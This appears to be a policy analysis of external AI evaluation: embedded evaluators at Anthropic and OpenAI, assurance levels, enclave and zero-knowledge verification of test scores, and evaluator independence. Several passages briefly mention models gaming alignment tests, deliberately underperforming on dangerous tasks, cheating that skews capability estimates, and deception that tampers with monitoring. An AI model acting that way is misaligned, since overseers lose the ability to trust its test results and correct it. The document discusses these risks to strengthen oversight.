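When Anthropic announced its agreement with METR, Irene Solaiman, now Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reports. Embedded work is hard to repeat because other evaluators can't get the same checkpoints and records. Companies could reduce this problem by preserving them so that a second group could repeat the most important analyses. That would also be a sensible response to redaction, since two evaluators who reached the same conclusion separately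 would deserve more trust than one.

### Levels of assurance

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed assurance levels that describe how much confidence an audit justifies. The levels are useful for comparing these arrangements, but the paper's many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, so these groups helped write the standard that applies to them.

| Level | Length | Typical access | What auditors could still miss |
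|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | API access to several versions, chains of thought, some internal information | Abilities that are hard to bring out, and deliberate concealment |
| 2: moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access, computing records, samples of training logs, interviews across the company | Problems in areas they didn't sample, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud |
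| 3: high | Several years | White-box access to all models, and authority to examine any system or decision | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, several separate audit teams, inspections at short notice | Very little, even if the company is trying hard to deceive them |

The first two levels differ mostly in how much the auditor relies on the company's claims. At level 1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing through an API found no sign that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, she might report that she had repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure. She would draw conclusions mainly from evidence she had gathered herself, and would check that the model she tested was the one the company had deployed.

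METR's ten-day test of Claude Opus 5.5 through an API falls within level 1. METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic fell between levels 1 and 2. It lasted eleven weeks and involved interviews, internal data and an unredacted risk report, all of which fit level 2. But level 2 also requires records of how a company allocates its computing power, and Anthropic cancelled that check. METR's current arrangement could reach level 2 if its staff can repeat internal tests and follow decisions as people make them. It can't reach level 3 while Anthropic can limit what they examine.

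Transluce's pilot is probably level 1 because it lasts six weeks and covers a selected set of tests. Apollo's is longer and includes training data and monitoring records, so it could approach level 2 on scheming, but it would provide little evidence about the rest of the company's safety. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error to judge a whole system or company from one part of it, and readers could easily make that mistake with a favourable report from a respected evaluator.

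Goodfire doesn't fit the scale well. It will study the models' internals, as auditors would normally do at the higher levels, but mainly to help OpenAI debug its training, and deep access alone doesn't qualify for a high level. Transluce's pilot is modest but shares one feature with level 3: an oversight body receives the full, unredacted report. For level 3, Brundage and colleagues would also let that body inspect the audit itself and would require someone other than the company to pay the auditors.

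In January the paper estimated that level 2 would be achievable by early to mid-2026. It gave early 2027 as a possible date for level 3 and late 2027 for level 4, if serious investment began soon. The pilots suggest that the level 2 estimate was a little optimistic. Evaluators appear to have the methods for much of level 2, but companies haven't yet agreed to all the access it needs.

### Why companies limit what evaluators see

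Anthropic says it withholds some information from the public because it could help malicious people, and some, such as details of computing power and training, because it is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to let evaluators see this information and publish their reasoned conclusions. This is a reasonable bargain, similar to an accountant auditing a company's books. It depends on the evaluators having good judgement, because the public can't repeat their work.

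Another justification for the November redactions was that, if AI is already speeding up AI research, publishing how Anthropic does it could help its competitors speed up too. Someone who worries about a race between AI developers has good reason to accept this. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial advantage, and readers can't tell which motive mattered more for any particular passage. An evaluator could help by stating whether it thinks each important redaction was necessary for safety. METR already has the right to say when redactions affected its conclusions, which is a step towards this.

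The amount of redaction also seems to depend heavily on the subject. In its report on an early 2026 pilot with four companies, which assessed the risk from internal AI agents, METR stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it noted. Research speed is much closer to the companies' trade secrets, so future assessments of it will probably also lose a lot of evidence to redaction.

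OpenAI's limits on staff and access have a plausible security purpose. Someone who copied a model's weights could do enormous harm. Transluce says OpenAI may screen its staff for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Security is a less convincing reason to restrict conversations with employees or to stop evaluators from publishing anything about an internal model. OpenAI could instead let them publish general findings, such as whether the model tried to deceive its users, without revealing how the model works.

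Gyges, who wrote in September before either company had published its terms, thinks the arrangement is misleading. He argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to be a meaningful check, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The comparison with bank supervisors does overstate METR's authority, because a bank can't ask its supervisors to leave. But METR's findings about the August risk report show that an evaluator without that kind of authority can still correct a company in public, though only while the company gives it access, and only on the subjects it is allowed to see.

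### Compared with government testers

Embedded evaluators can look at the company as well as its models, whereas governments generally test models. They may also have more time. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and Apollo spent four months at OpenAI, both longer than the 30-day review in the June 2026 executive order. Embedded evaluators can also start during training, when a developer can more easily change course.

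The 30-day review also depends on a planned release, so it could miss a powerful model that a developer used only for its own research and might never release. METR's agreement with Anthropic covers such models better, and its work at OpenAI will include records from an unfinished stage of development. Government testers could seek the same kind of access through their voluntary agreements, and the British institute has the technical staff to use it.

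Governments still have an advantage in weapons tests that need classified knowledge, which outside evaluators don't get from access to Anthropic's internal systems. Government testers can also compare results from many companies. METR has begun to do this through its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, but it has to negotiate each agreement and follow different publication rules under each.

Embedded evaluators also lack the legal powers of the EU's AI Office. Anthropic could cancel METR's check of its computing power without giving the public a reason, whereas a developer that refused a lawful demand from the AI Office would risk a fine.

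## Proving test results with cryptography and sealed hardware

Readers of METR's redacted report on Anthropic couldn't see some of the evidence and had to trust METR's judgement of it. Cryptographic checks, which Buterin supports, could replace some of that trust. They are best suited to showing that a particular model got a particular score on a particular test.

Suppose an evaluator wants to test a closed model on 1,000 secret questions about cyberattacks. If she sends them through an API, she has to trust the developer not to train on them, as Epoch AI had to trust OpenAI with FrontierMath. The developer could send her its weights instead, but a leak would give away its most valuable asset. OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for analysing data that owners won't share, argues in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that until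 2026, one side always had to accept such a risk. The public sees only the score and has to trust whoever publishes it.

### Testing inside a sealed processor

One solution is to put the weights and the questions on a machine that neither side can look into. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected part of a computer whose contents even its owner shouldn't be able to read or change. The chip's manufacturer builds in a secret key, which the chip uses to sign statements, called attestations, about the software it is running.

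A test in an enclave goes roughly like this:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on the program that will run the test and on what it may output.
2. The enclave loads the program and signs an attestation that includes the program's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program.
3. Each side checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the hash matches the program they agreed on.
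4. The developer sends its weights and the evaluator sends her questions, both encrypted so that only the enclave can read them.
5. The program puts the questions to the model. The enclave releases the agreed output with a signed record of which model, questions and program produced it.

The agreement on output protects the developer, because a malicious test program could otherwise print the weights along with the score.

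In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl and colleagues proposed running safety benchmarks on sealed hardware so that users as well as auditors could verify that a model complied with a standard. They accepted that everyone would still have to trust the hardware's maker.

OpenMined had already tried a small version with staff from Anthropic and the UK institute. According to its *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, the pilot used an enclave on an Nvidia H100, a graphics processor (GPU) common in AI data centres. GPT-2, a small public model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and the questions came from a public biology dataset, so the pilot tested the setup without any secret models or data.

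*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes tests in August 2026 in which the developer and the evaluators both used real secrets. The model was a proprietary Google model, which OpenMined identifies as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, tested it with unreleased prompts from MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested it with prompts of its own. Neither evaluator could see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the model's responses.

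This was an advance, but Flash-Lite is a small model two generations behind Gemini 4. The enclaves also ran on Google's cloud, so Google supplied the security service and controlled the machines used to test its own model. Repeating the test in another company's data centre would be more convincing.

Enclaves can also have flaws. *Attestable Audits* cites BadRAM, a practical attack that feeds a processor false information about its memory. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, points out that users must trust the chip maker's keys and firmware, as well as the chip's resistance to attacks that infer secrets from side effects such as timing. GPU enclaves don't cover Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips, so a developer that normally uses those would have to run its model on different hardware for the test.

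The main advantage of enclaves is speed. Song cites measurements on an H100 in which the enclave reduced tokens processed per second by 2.9% when the chip handled 64 requests at once, and by 15.4% when it handled one at a time. Even with the larger reduction, a 24-hour test would take about 28 hours.

These methods would be useful to government testers, since some of their questions are too sensitive to send to a developer. NIST has agreed to work with OpenMined on evaluations that use OpenMined's software, and plans to apply the lessons to voluntary standards. It is less clear whether any government would put classified questions into a commercial cloud.

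### Proving a score without showing the weights

The other solution relies on mathematics instead of a trusted chip. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that a particular hidden model gave particular answers.

The developer first publishes a commitment, a short string computed from the model's weights that ties the developer to those weights without revealing them. If the developer later changes the weights, its proofs will no longer match the commitment. The evaluator then sends questions, and the developer runs the model and produces a proof for each answer. Anyone with the commitment, questions, answers and proofs can check the proofs on an ordinary computer and then mark the answers themselves.

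Checking can be much cheaper than repeating the work. Most of the computation in a language model is matrix multiplication. Suppose a developer claims that multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices, *A* and *B*, gives *C*. The checker picks a random vector *r* and tests whether:

*A*(*Br*) = *Cr*

This check takes about 3*n*² multiplications, while the textbook method of computing *AB* takes *n*³. For *n* = 1,000, that is 3 million instead of a billion. If each entry of *r* can take *p* equally likely values, a wrong *C* passes with probability at most 1/*p*. Proof systems for language models use related shortcuts, extend them to the model's other operations, and add cryptography to hide the matrices.

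South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) applied zero-knowledge proofs to whole evaluations in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*. A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that people can check without exchanging messages with whoever made it. South and colleagues combined proofs about a model's outputs into a certificate that the model, whose weights are fixed and private, reached a stated level of performance or fairness. They demonstrated this on a range of real models.

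The certificates covered public test questions. The method is weaker for secret questions because the developer has to see them to produce the proof. The developer commits to its weights first, so it can't train the tested model on the questions, but it could train its next model on them. An evaluator could therefore safely use secret questions only once, whereas an enclave would let her keep them secret and reuse them.

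### From GPT-2 to 400 billion parameters

Early systems were far too slow for large models. Song reports that one from 2024 needed about an hour on 128 virtual processors for a version of GPT-2 with 81 million parameters. Another took 13 minutes on one GPU for a model with 13 billion parameters. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* cites 150 seconds per token for an 8-billion-parameter model on a single processor core. At that rate, a 1,000-token answer would take almost 42 hours. It also reports that Attestable, a startup, announced $20 million in funding in August 2026 and declared the problem of practical proofs solved, but according to Attestable's technical post, inputs are limited to 16,000 tokens.

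Anthropic released a much larger demonstration in November, with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. The system, called FlashProve, lets a provider commit to a model and prove that a given reply came from it. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could also help verify compliance with requirements to slow AI development.

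The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters, of which it uses about 17 billion for any one token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives the main figures:

- Committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes, and one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests.
- One H100, with 24 processor cores and about 290 GB of memory, can prove about 110 tokens per second.
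- The proof for a 1,024-token request takes up 18.78 MB, and checking it takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads.
- Proving takes about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested.

At these speeds, a test of 1,000 questions with 1,024 tokens each would take about 2.6 hours to prove on one GPU and 4.7 hours to check. Nearly any evaluator or developer could afford that much computing time. Tests of agents would take longer. If METR's roughly 1,000 runs on a model used a million tokens each, the proofs would take one GPU about 105 days, or a hundred GPUs about a day. The actual time would be higher still, because the work per token grows as the text gets longer.

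Anthropic calls this "intermediate progress", according to *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026). The team proved the protocol's security properties in Lean but doesn't promise that its paper, the Lean version and the running code match, so people have to check that by hand.

A more basic problem is that FlashProve doesn't prove exactly what a production system computes. It uses whole-number arithmetic on a compressed copy of the model, while companies normally serve models with floating-point arithmetic, which rounds differently. When two next words are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may diverge. A developer could therefore get a valid certificate for a model that behaves slightly differently from its product.

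Song's FlashProve-Next is meant to prove the production computation itself by checking random pieces of it. Each extra check, like each extra independent tester, makes it less likely that an error goes undetected. If half of the computation is wrong, the chance that 105 random checks all miss it is 2⁻¹⁰⁵. A dishonest provider could try repeatedly, but even after 2⁶⁴ attempts its chance of success would be about one in two trillion.

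These odds apply only to a provider that gets at least half the computation wrong. At the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation on every reply and still pass. Lowering the threshold to 10% would multiply the work of proving by about 6.6. Song's largest full demonstration used a model with only 0.6 billion parameters and took almost ten minutes to prove a reply, about a hundred times as long as generating it.

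| | Enclave | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees the weights | Only the developer | Only the developer |
| Who sees the questions | Only the evaluator | Both |
| What the public must trust | The chip, its maker and the agreed program | The cryptography and the checking software |
| Cost | Roughly 3–15% lower speed | Roughly 72–94 times the GPU time |
| Leading demonstration | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a closed model | Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model |

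Enclaves are therefore the better choice for most secret tests today, and there is no obvious technical reason why they couldn't hold a leading model. Proofs now work for short exchanges with large models, but they still require a lot of computation for long tests of agents. Neither demonstration tested one of the strongest models for dangerous capabilities.

### Networks that pay checkers in tokens

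Some blockchain projects pay strangers to check AI computations. Checkers deposit tokens, a form of cryptocurrency, and can lose them if they report a false result. In the two schemes Song describes, proof of sampling and VeriLLM, checkers verify an answer by running the model again, so they need a copy of it. They therefore can't check closed models unless the developer gives them the weights.

Token networks' incentives also suit questions with a definite answer, such as whether a computation was correct, better than the question of whether a model is safe. Developers and governments cite evaluators like METR and the state institutes, but neither group appears to rely on safety results from a token network.

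### What a valid result leaves open

An attestation or proof can be valid even if the test is bad. Epoch AI had to correct or remove 42% of the problems in the main FrontierMath set. If a developer had run the original version in an enclave, the chip would have signed a misleading score. The developer couldn't have objected to the faulty questions because it wouldn't have seen them. The organisers could reduce this risk by letting a second evaluator review the questions before the test.

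The developer also chooses which model to submit. It could commit to a version specially trained to refuse more often, or to one that deliberately does badly on tasks it detects as dangerous. Song cites an attack called Hollow-LLM, in which a provider fills a seemingly large model with weights that contribute almost nothing. The proofs remain valid because the provider did commit to those weights. An embedded evaluator could help by watching the developer compute the commitment from the same files its staff and customers use.

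FlashProve could help show whether the public gets the model that evaluators tested. If the evaluator publishes the commitment along with the score, a customer can check later replies against it. Otherwise people have to infer a substitution from the replies alone, and Song reports that statistical tests for this fail when a provider uses a different model for 20% of replies or fewer.

Proving every reply would take far too much computation, but proving a random one in a hundred would take slightly less than running the model on all of them. The provider would have to commit to its replies before learning which ones it must prove. If it had used a cheaper model for 500 of them, it would have more than a 99% chance of being caught. An evaluator who already holds the weights can use a method that takes even less computation. Song describes TOPLOC, which records 258 bytes for every 32 tokens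 and lets the evaluator check them by running the text through the model once. For 1,024 tokens, the record is about 8 KB, compared with FlashProve's 18.78 MB.

A proof about a model covers only what the provider has committed to. Many products add filters that run separately from the model, and a provider could weaken one without affecting the proof. Each new version of the model also needs a new commitment and, ideally, a new test. And a proof about one computation doesn't cover the others a company is running, so it can't show that the company isn't training or using a more dangerous model internally.

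## How evaluators are paid, chosen and protected

A cryptographic proof can show that nobody altered a score, but people still have to choose the tests and interpret the results. If those people depend on the company that built the model, the company can influence them without asking for a particular conclusion.

### Ways to influence an evaluator

The most familiar threat to an evaluator's independence is money from the company being evaluated. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees. Andersen overlooked signs of fraud rather than upset a valuable client, and Enron collapsed.

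The hope of repeat business can have the same effect. If a critical report makes an evaluator 30 percentage points more likely to lose a $2 million contract, publishing it costs the evaluator an expected $600,000 in revenue. A company can also get a favourable report by choosing the most lenient of several evaluators, even if all of them are honest and nobody edits the report.

An evaluator that takes no fees from a company can still lose the access that company gives it, as METR acknowledged when it criticised Anthropic's redactions. Its staff may hope to work for the company later. Koivula and Tlaie point out that some evaluators come from AI companies and may own shares in them that they can't yet sell. Others have friends or partners there. A small nonprofit may also soften a finding because it can't afford to defend a lawsuit, even a weak one.

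### The Gujarat experiment

The best experimental evidence on auditors' independence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants with a high potential for pollution have had to hire and pay a private firm to audit them each year. The auditors measure pollution on three visits and report the results to the plant and the state regulator.

The system had strong safeguards on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off those that filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But auditors and people at the plants told researchers that a plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000 rupees, about $200, far less than it cost to take the measurements.

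Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. Their sample had 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly selected about half of these and changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
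- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees. Other plants reported paying about 24,000.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on their accuracy. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

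To score accuracy, the researchers took the difference between the auditor's reading and the repeat reading for each pollutant *p*, and divided it by the standard deviation of the repeat readings:

Δₚ = (auditor's reading − repeat reading) / σₚ

Each auditor's overall score was the mean of two averages, one of the scores for six water pollutants and one of the scores for three air pollutants. An auditor whose readings matched the repeat readings exactly scored zero.

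Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant met the pollution standard, and many of the false readings were just below the limit. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from selecting better auditors.

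The plants also became cleaner. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cut their emissions. These plants faced the greatest risk from an accurate report, since the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for large violations and could order a plant to close or have its electricity cut off.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depended on one another, because without repeat checks a plant could pay its auditor on the side, and without random assignment auditors known for leniency would still attract clients. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries.

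### How far the result applies to AI

Companies don't openly buy false reports from AI evaluators, so better rules would probably change evaluators' findings by much less than 80%. Their accuracy is also harder to check, and paying them for accuracy would require someone to know the right answer. Two teams can measure the same chimney with the same instrument, but METR's time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 to more than 270 hours depending on how METR counted cheating.

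A second team could still repeat parts of an AI evaluation, such as scoring a random sample of transcripts. Assigning evaluators at random would be harder, because only a few organisations can investigate whether a frontier model is scheming against its developer, whereas Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. The plants also had a regulator to fear, while most AI companies outside the EU have no equivalent.

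The same firms reported more honestly when someone else chose, paid and checked them, and that finding still applies to AI evaluation. An evaluator's integrity matters, but relying on it alone is a mistake when the terms of the work reward leniency.

### The evaluators' own rules

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside evaluators, has tried to set such terms. Its AEF-1 standard lists minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. The forum also published an open letter on embedded evaluators on 18 September 2026, before Anthropic and OpenAI had settled their arrangements. More than 100 people signed it in a personal capacity, including Geoffrey Hinton, Arvind Narayanan, staff of METR and Transluce, and a former chief AI officer of the NSA.

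The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) has five conditions:

1. **Independence.** AI companies must not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it, and its pay must not depend on what it finds. The evaluator has full editorial control, and discloses and reduces its conflicts of interest.
2. **Variety.** Each company brings in several evaluators with different expertise. They may publish their disagreements with one another and with the company's staff.
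3. **Transparency.** Evaluators publish their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak freely to the company's board. The company gets a limited time to request redactions, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
4. **Protection from retaliation.** Companies don't punish evaluators for unflattering findings or reasonable methods. Evaluators have some protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding they can count on after a critical report.
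5. **Access.** Evaluators can use the same systems, data and offices as senior employees who do similar risk assessments, apart from sensitive data about customers and other third parties. They can talk to relevant staff one to one.

The ban on other significant business would have applied to Andersen's work for Enron, and it might also apply to Accenture, one of Anthropic's outside evaluators. In December 2025 Accenture and Anthropic announced a multi-year partnership to help businesses adopt Claude. A firm that earns money by promoting a product has a reason not to criticise it, even if different employees do the promotion and the evaluation.

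The transparency condition is the weakest, because "intellectual property" can cover nearly anything a company wants to hide. Anthropic could probably have justified most of its November redactions on that ground. A stricter rule would require the company to explain each redaction to someone outside the company who has seen the original.

The signatories cite AEF-1 as an example of how to turn such principles into a standard, and point to early adoption by METR, Transluce and SecureBio. The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman is unconvinced. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1 leaves large gaps:

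- Its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers.
- Evaluators must disclose whether a competitor of the tested company owns part of them, but the standard doesn't expressly bar a competitor from controlling them.
- It is lenient about family, friends and colleagues.
- It can't stop an evaluator from worrying about future access.
- Donors may have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

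To illustrate, he imagines a man who co-founds an AI company with his sister, gives her his shares, and leaves to start an evaluation group. Their father, whom they had asked to invest in the company, funds the group through his charity. While the brother is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary.

Some of these gaps would be easy to close. A standard could require evaluators to disclose past employment and job offers, and to withdraw from work on a close relative's company. But rules for evaluators can't solve the problem of future access, because the company controls that access. The forum would need a promise from the company, such as access for a fixed term that the company can't cut short because of a critical finding.

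### Who pays METR, Apollo and Transluce

METR relies on donations and grants rather than fees from AI companies, but the companies let it use their models for free. Gyges argues that this is a kind of payment, because the companies sell usage and the amount METR gets could be worth millions of dollars. Free access gives companies less influence than a fee would, because METR can't pay salaries with it, but METR couldn't run many of its tests without it. Donors could pay for METR's use of released models at the normal price, though they can't buy access to unreleased ones.

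OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs but pays it no fee, and it is unclear whether OpenAI pays Apollo one. A fee wouldn't necessarily break the forum's conditions, which allow a fixed fee but ban pay that depends on the findings. The Gujarat auditors' problem was partly that plants could rehire them, so a fixed fee from the company is a weaker safeguard than it may seem.

Anthropic's test of independence is that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. The equity rule is clear and sensible, but the rule on operational dependence is hard to reconcile with embedding evaluators in a company, since METR's team at Anthropic relies on the company for its equipment, workspace and data.

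### The case against METR

Gyges thinks METR fails as a check on Anthropic for reasons that no contract would fix, the most serious being personal ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges writes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally be disqualified by a conflict of interest, and suggests that METR pay an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly.

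The objection about donations concerns METR's links to a funder with ties to Anthropic. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder of nonprofit work on AI safety, and its main donors have invested in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. METR split off from an organisation that Coefficient funded. It has since mostly cut that tie, but it recently received $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that Coefficient had funded. Gyges suspects everyone expected the money to reach METR, but concedes there is no proof.

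Gyges also points out that METR has about 35 employees, few of whom work on evaluations, while Anthropic has thousands, and blames METR for not correcting Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors.

METR's record is the best evidence against the charge that it is too close to Anthropic. In November METR publicly disagreed with part of the company's risk report, and it disclosed the extent of the company's redactions. An evaluator that wanted to please Anthropic would have done neither. But both reports appeared after Gyges's essay had drawn attention to METR's conflicts of interest, and two reports can't rule out a subtler bias in METR's choice of questions.

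METR's terms have also improved. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review for METR or redacted any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and its feedback led only to minor changes that did not alter the conclusions. The review was fairly light and relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. Under the October agreement, Anthropic no longer has a veto.

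On the comparison with bank supervisors, METR had described its role more modestly years earlier. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says that METR never meant to claim it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight, and that nobody should regard its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as an audit. This shows that METR hadn't sought the role Amodei described, but it doesn't correct what he wrote in September 2026.

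Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, questions whether anyone can yet do the job Amodei has in mind. She thinks outside groups should aim to verify companies' commitments, but that talk of "auditing" is premature because the science of loss-of-control risk is so young. Companies rarely make standardised claims about risk that someone could clearly confirm or refute, and a model may do well on alignment tests only because training taught it to game them. She wants the evidence to be public so that researchers can develop proper standards and don't have to rely on an evaluator's private judgement.

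Cotra's argument makes METR's personal ties more important. A friend of the company can report a clear test result as accurately as anyone else, but when the evidence is ambiguous and largely secret, readers depend on the evaluator's judgement, which friendship is more likely to affect. A public conflict-of-interest review of the kind Gyges suggests would take little effort and make METR more credible.

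The investments of Coefficient's donors may be a bigger problem for METR's work at other companies. A donor who owns part of Anthropic could gain from a harsh report on OpenAI, and METR now evaluates both. There is no sign that donors have influenced METR's findings, but readers of its reports on OpenAI should know about the connection.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. After the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI asked METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. About a month later, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three members of its safety team. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it.

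The *Wall Street Journal* first reported on 1 October that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. According to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, the company later told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it didn't give specific reasons or link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report, quotes the company's statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

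The researchers gave a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, but not in writing, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

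In a joint letter on 8 October, the three denied wrongdoing in their contact with METR. They also denied leaking concerns to the news site *The Information* about how well OpenAI could monitor its Astra model. According to the letter, Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. The three feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR or to restrict outside evaluators.

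The public evidence isn't enough to show who is right. OpenAI may have had good reasons that it can't discuss. The three gave different explanations, which would fit its claim that there were several violations, but only OpenAI can say what those violations were. It didn't stop working with METR, but it now restricts whom some assessors can talk to, which is close to what the researchers had warned about.

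Whatever the reasons for the dismissals, other employees may now hesitate to speak frankly to evaluators. The forum's letter calls for candid conversations with staff, but its protection against retaliation covers only the evaluators. A better agreement would protect employees too. It could specify in advance what they may share, and let an independent person review any attempt to discipline someone for what they told an evaluator. The company could then punish a real leak without making other employees afraid to talk to evaluators.

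### Other ways to pay and choose evaluators

Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. An independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million for a leading company in 2025. If an evaluator costs $500,000 a year to employ, a $30 million contribution would pay for 60 evaluators, ten times as many as METR has inside Anthropic.

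Companies have set up their own inspections before. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It grew into the inspection organisations known as TÜV. But the boiler owners had much to gain from preventing explosions on their own premises. AI companies would suffer only part of the harm from a catastrophe, so they have less reason to pay for strict inspectors.

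A pooled fund would prevent one company from punishing its evaluator by taking its business elsewhere. The fund would still depend on the industry, and an evaluator who concluded that nobody could safely train the next generation of models would upset all the contributors. A company could also leave the fund after a bad report unless it had committed its money for several years.

The other remedies weaken different kinds of influence:

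| Remedy | What it weakens | What remains | Does it need a government? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled industry fund | One company's control over fees | Dependence on the industry and on access | Only to make unwilling companies pay |
| Random assignment | Shopping for a lenient evaluator | A shortage of qualified evaluators | Only to bind companies that won't agree |
| Philanthropy | Dependence on company fees | Donors' investments and priorities | No |
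| Public money | Dependence on companies and donors | Political pressure | Yes |
| Rotation | Close ties that develop over time | The value of a reputation for leniency | Only to bind companies that won't agree |
| Repeat checks | Careless or slanted reporting | The second team's need for access | Only to bind companies that won't agree |

Rotation is probably the least useful of these by itself. Gujarat already had a three-year limit when 29% of its auditors' readings falsely showed compliance, because a lenient auditor could expect work from other plants. Listed companies in the UK have to change auditors after a set period, and Koivula and Tlaie want a similar rule for AI. But an embedded evaluator may need months to learn how a company works, and a replacement would have to start again. It would be better to rotate individual staff within an evaluation organisation, with some overlap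 so that knowledge isn't lost.

Random assignment would do more, at least for routine work that several groups can do, such as checking a company's benchmark scores or testing its safeguards against jailbreaks. When the work needs rare skills, a fund could choose the evaluator and have a second group repeat a random sample of its work. This would keep two central features of the Gujarat experiment without needing dozens of interchangeable evaluators.

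The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) calls for a new body to accredit and fund evaluators, arguing that safety claims now rely entirely on tests run by companies or by testers they select. That is an exaggeration, since METR and CAISI have tested open-weight models uninvited, but it is true of most evidence about unreleased models. A clearinghouse would give evaluators an alternative to company money. It would also have great power over them, because a group that lost its approval could lose its accreditation and its income together. People who want many independent testers should prefer to keep decisions about accreditation and funding separate.

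Accreditation can also make weak evaluations look respectable. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could ignore the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. For example, a company certified by an approved evaluator might cite this as a defence in court, even if the evaluator never examined the problem that caused the harm.

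The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop its AI Office held about evaluators' qualifications and independence. Public criteria would let a new group qualify without first winning a company's trust, and they could apply to evaluators regardless of who pays them.

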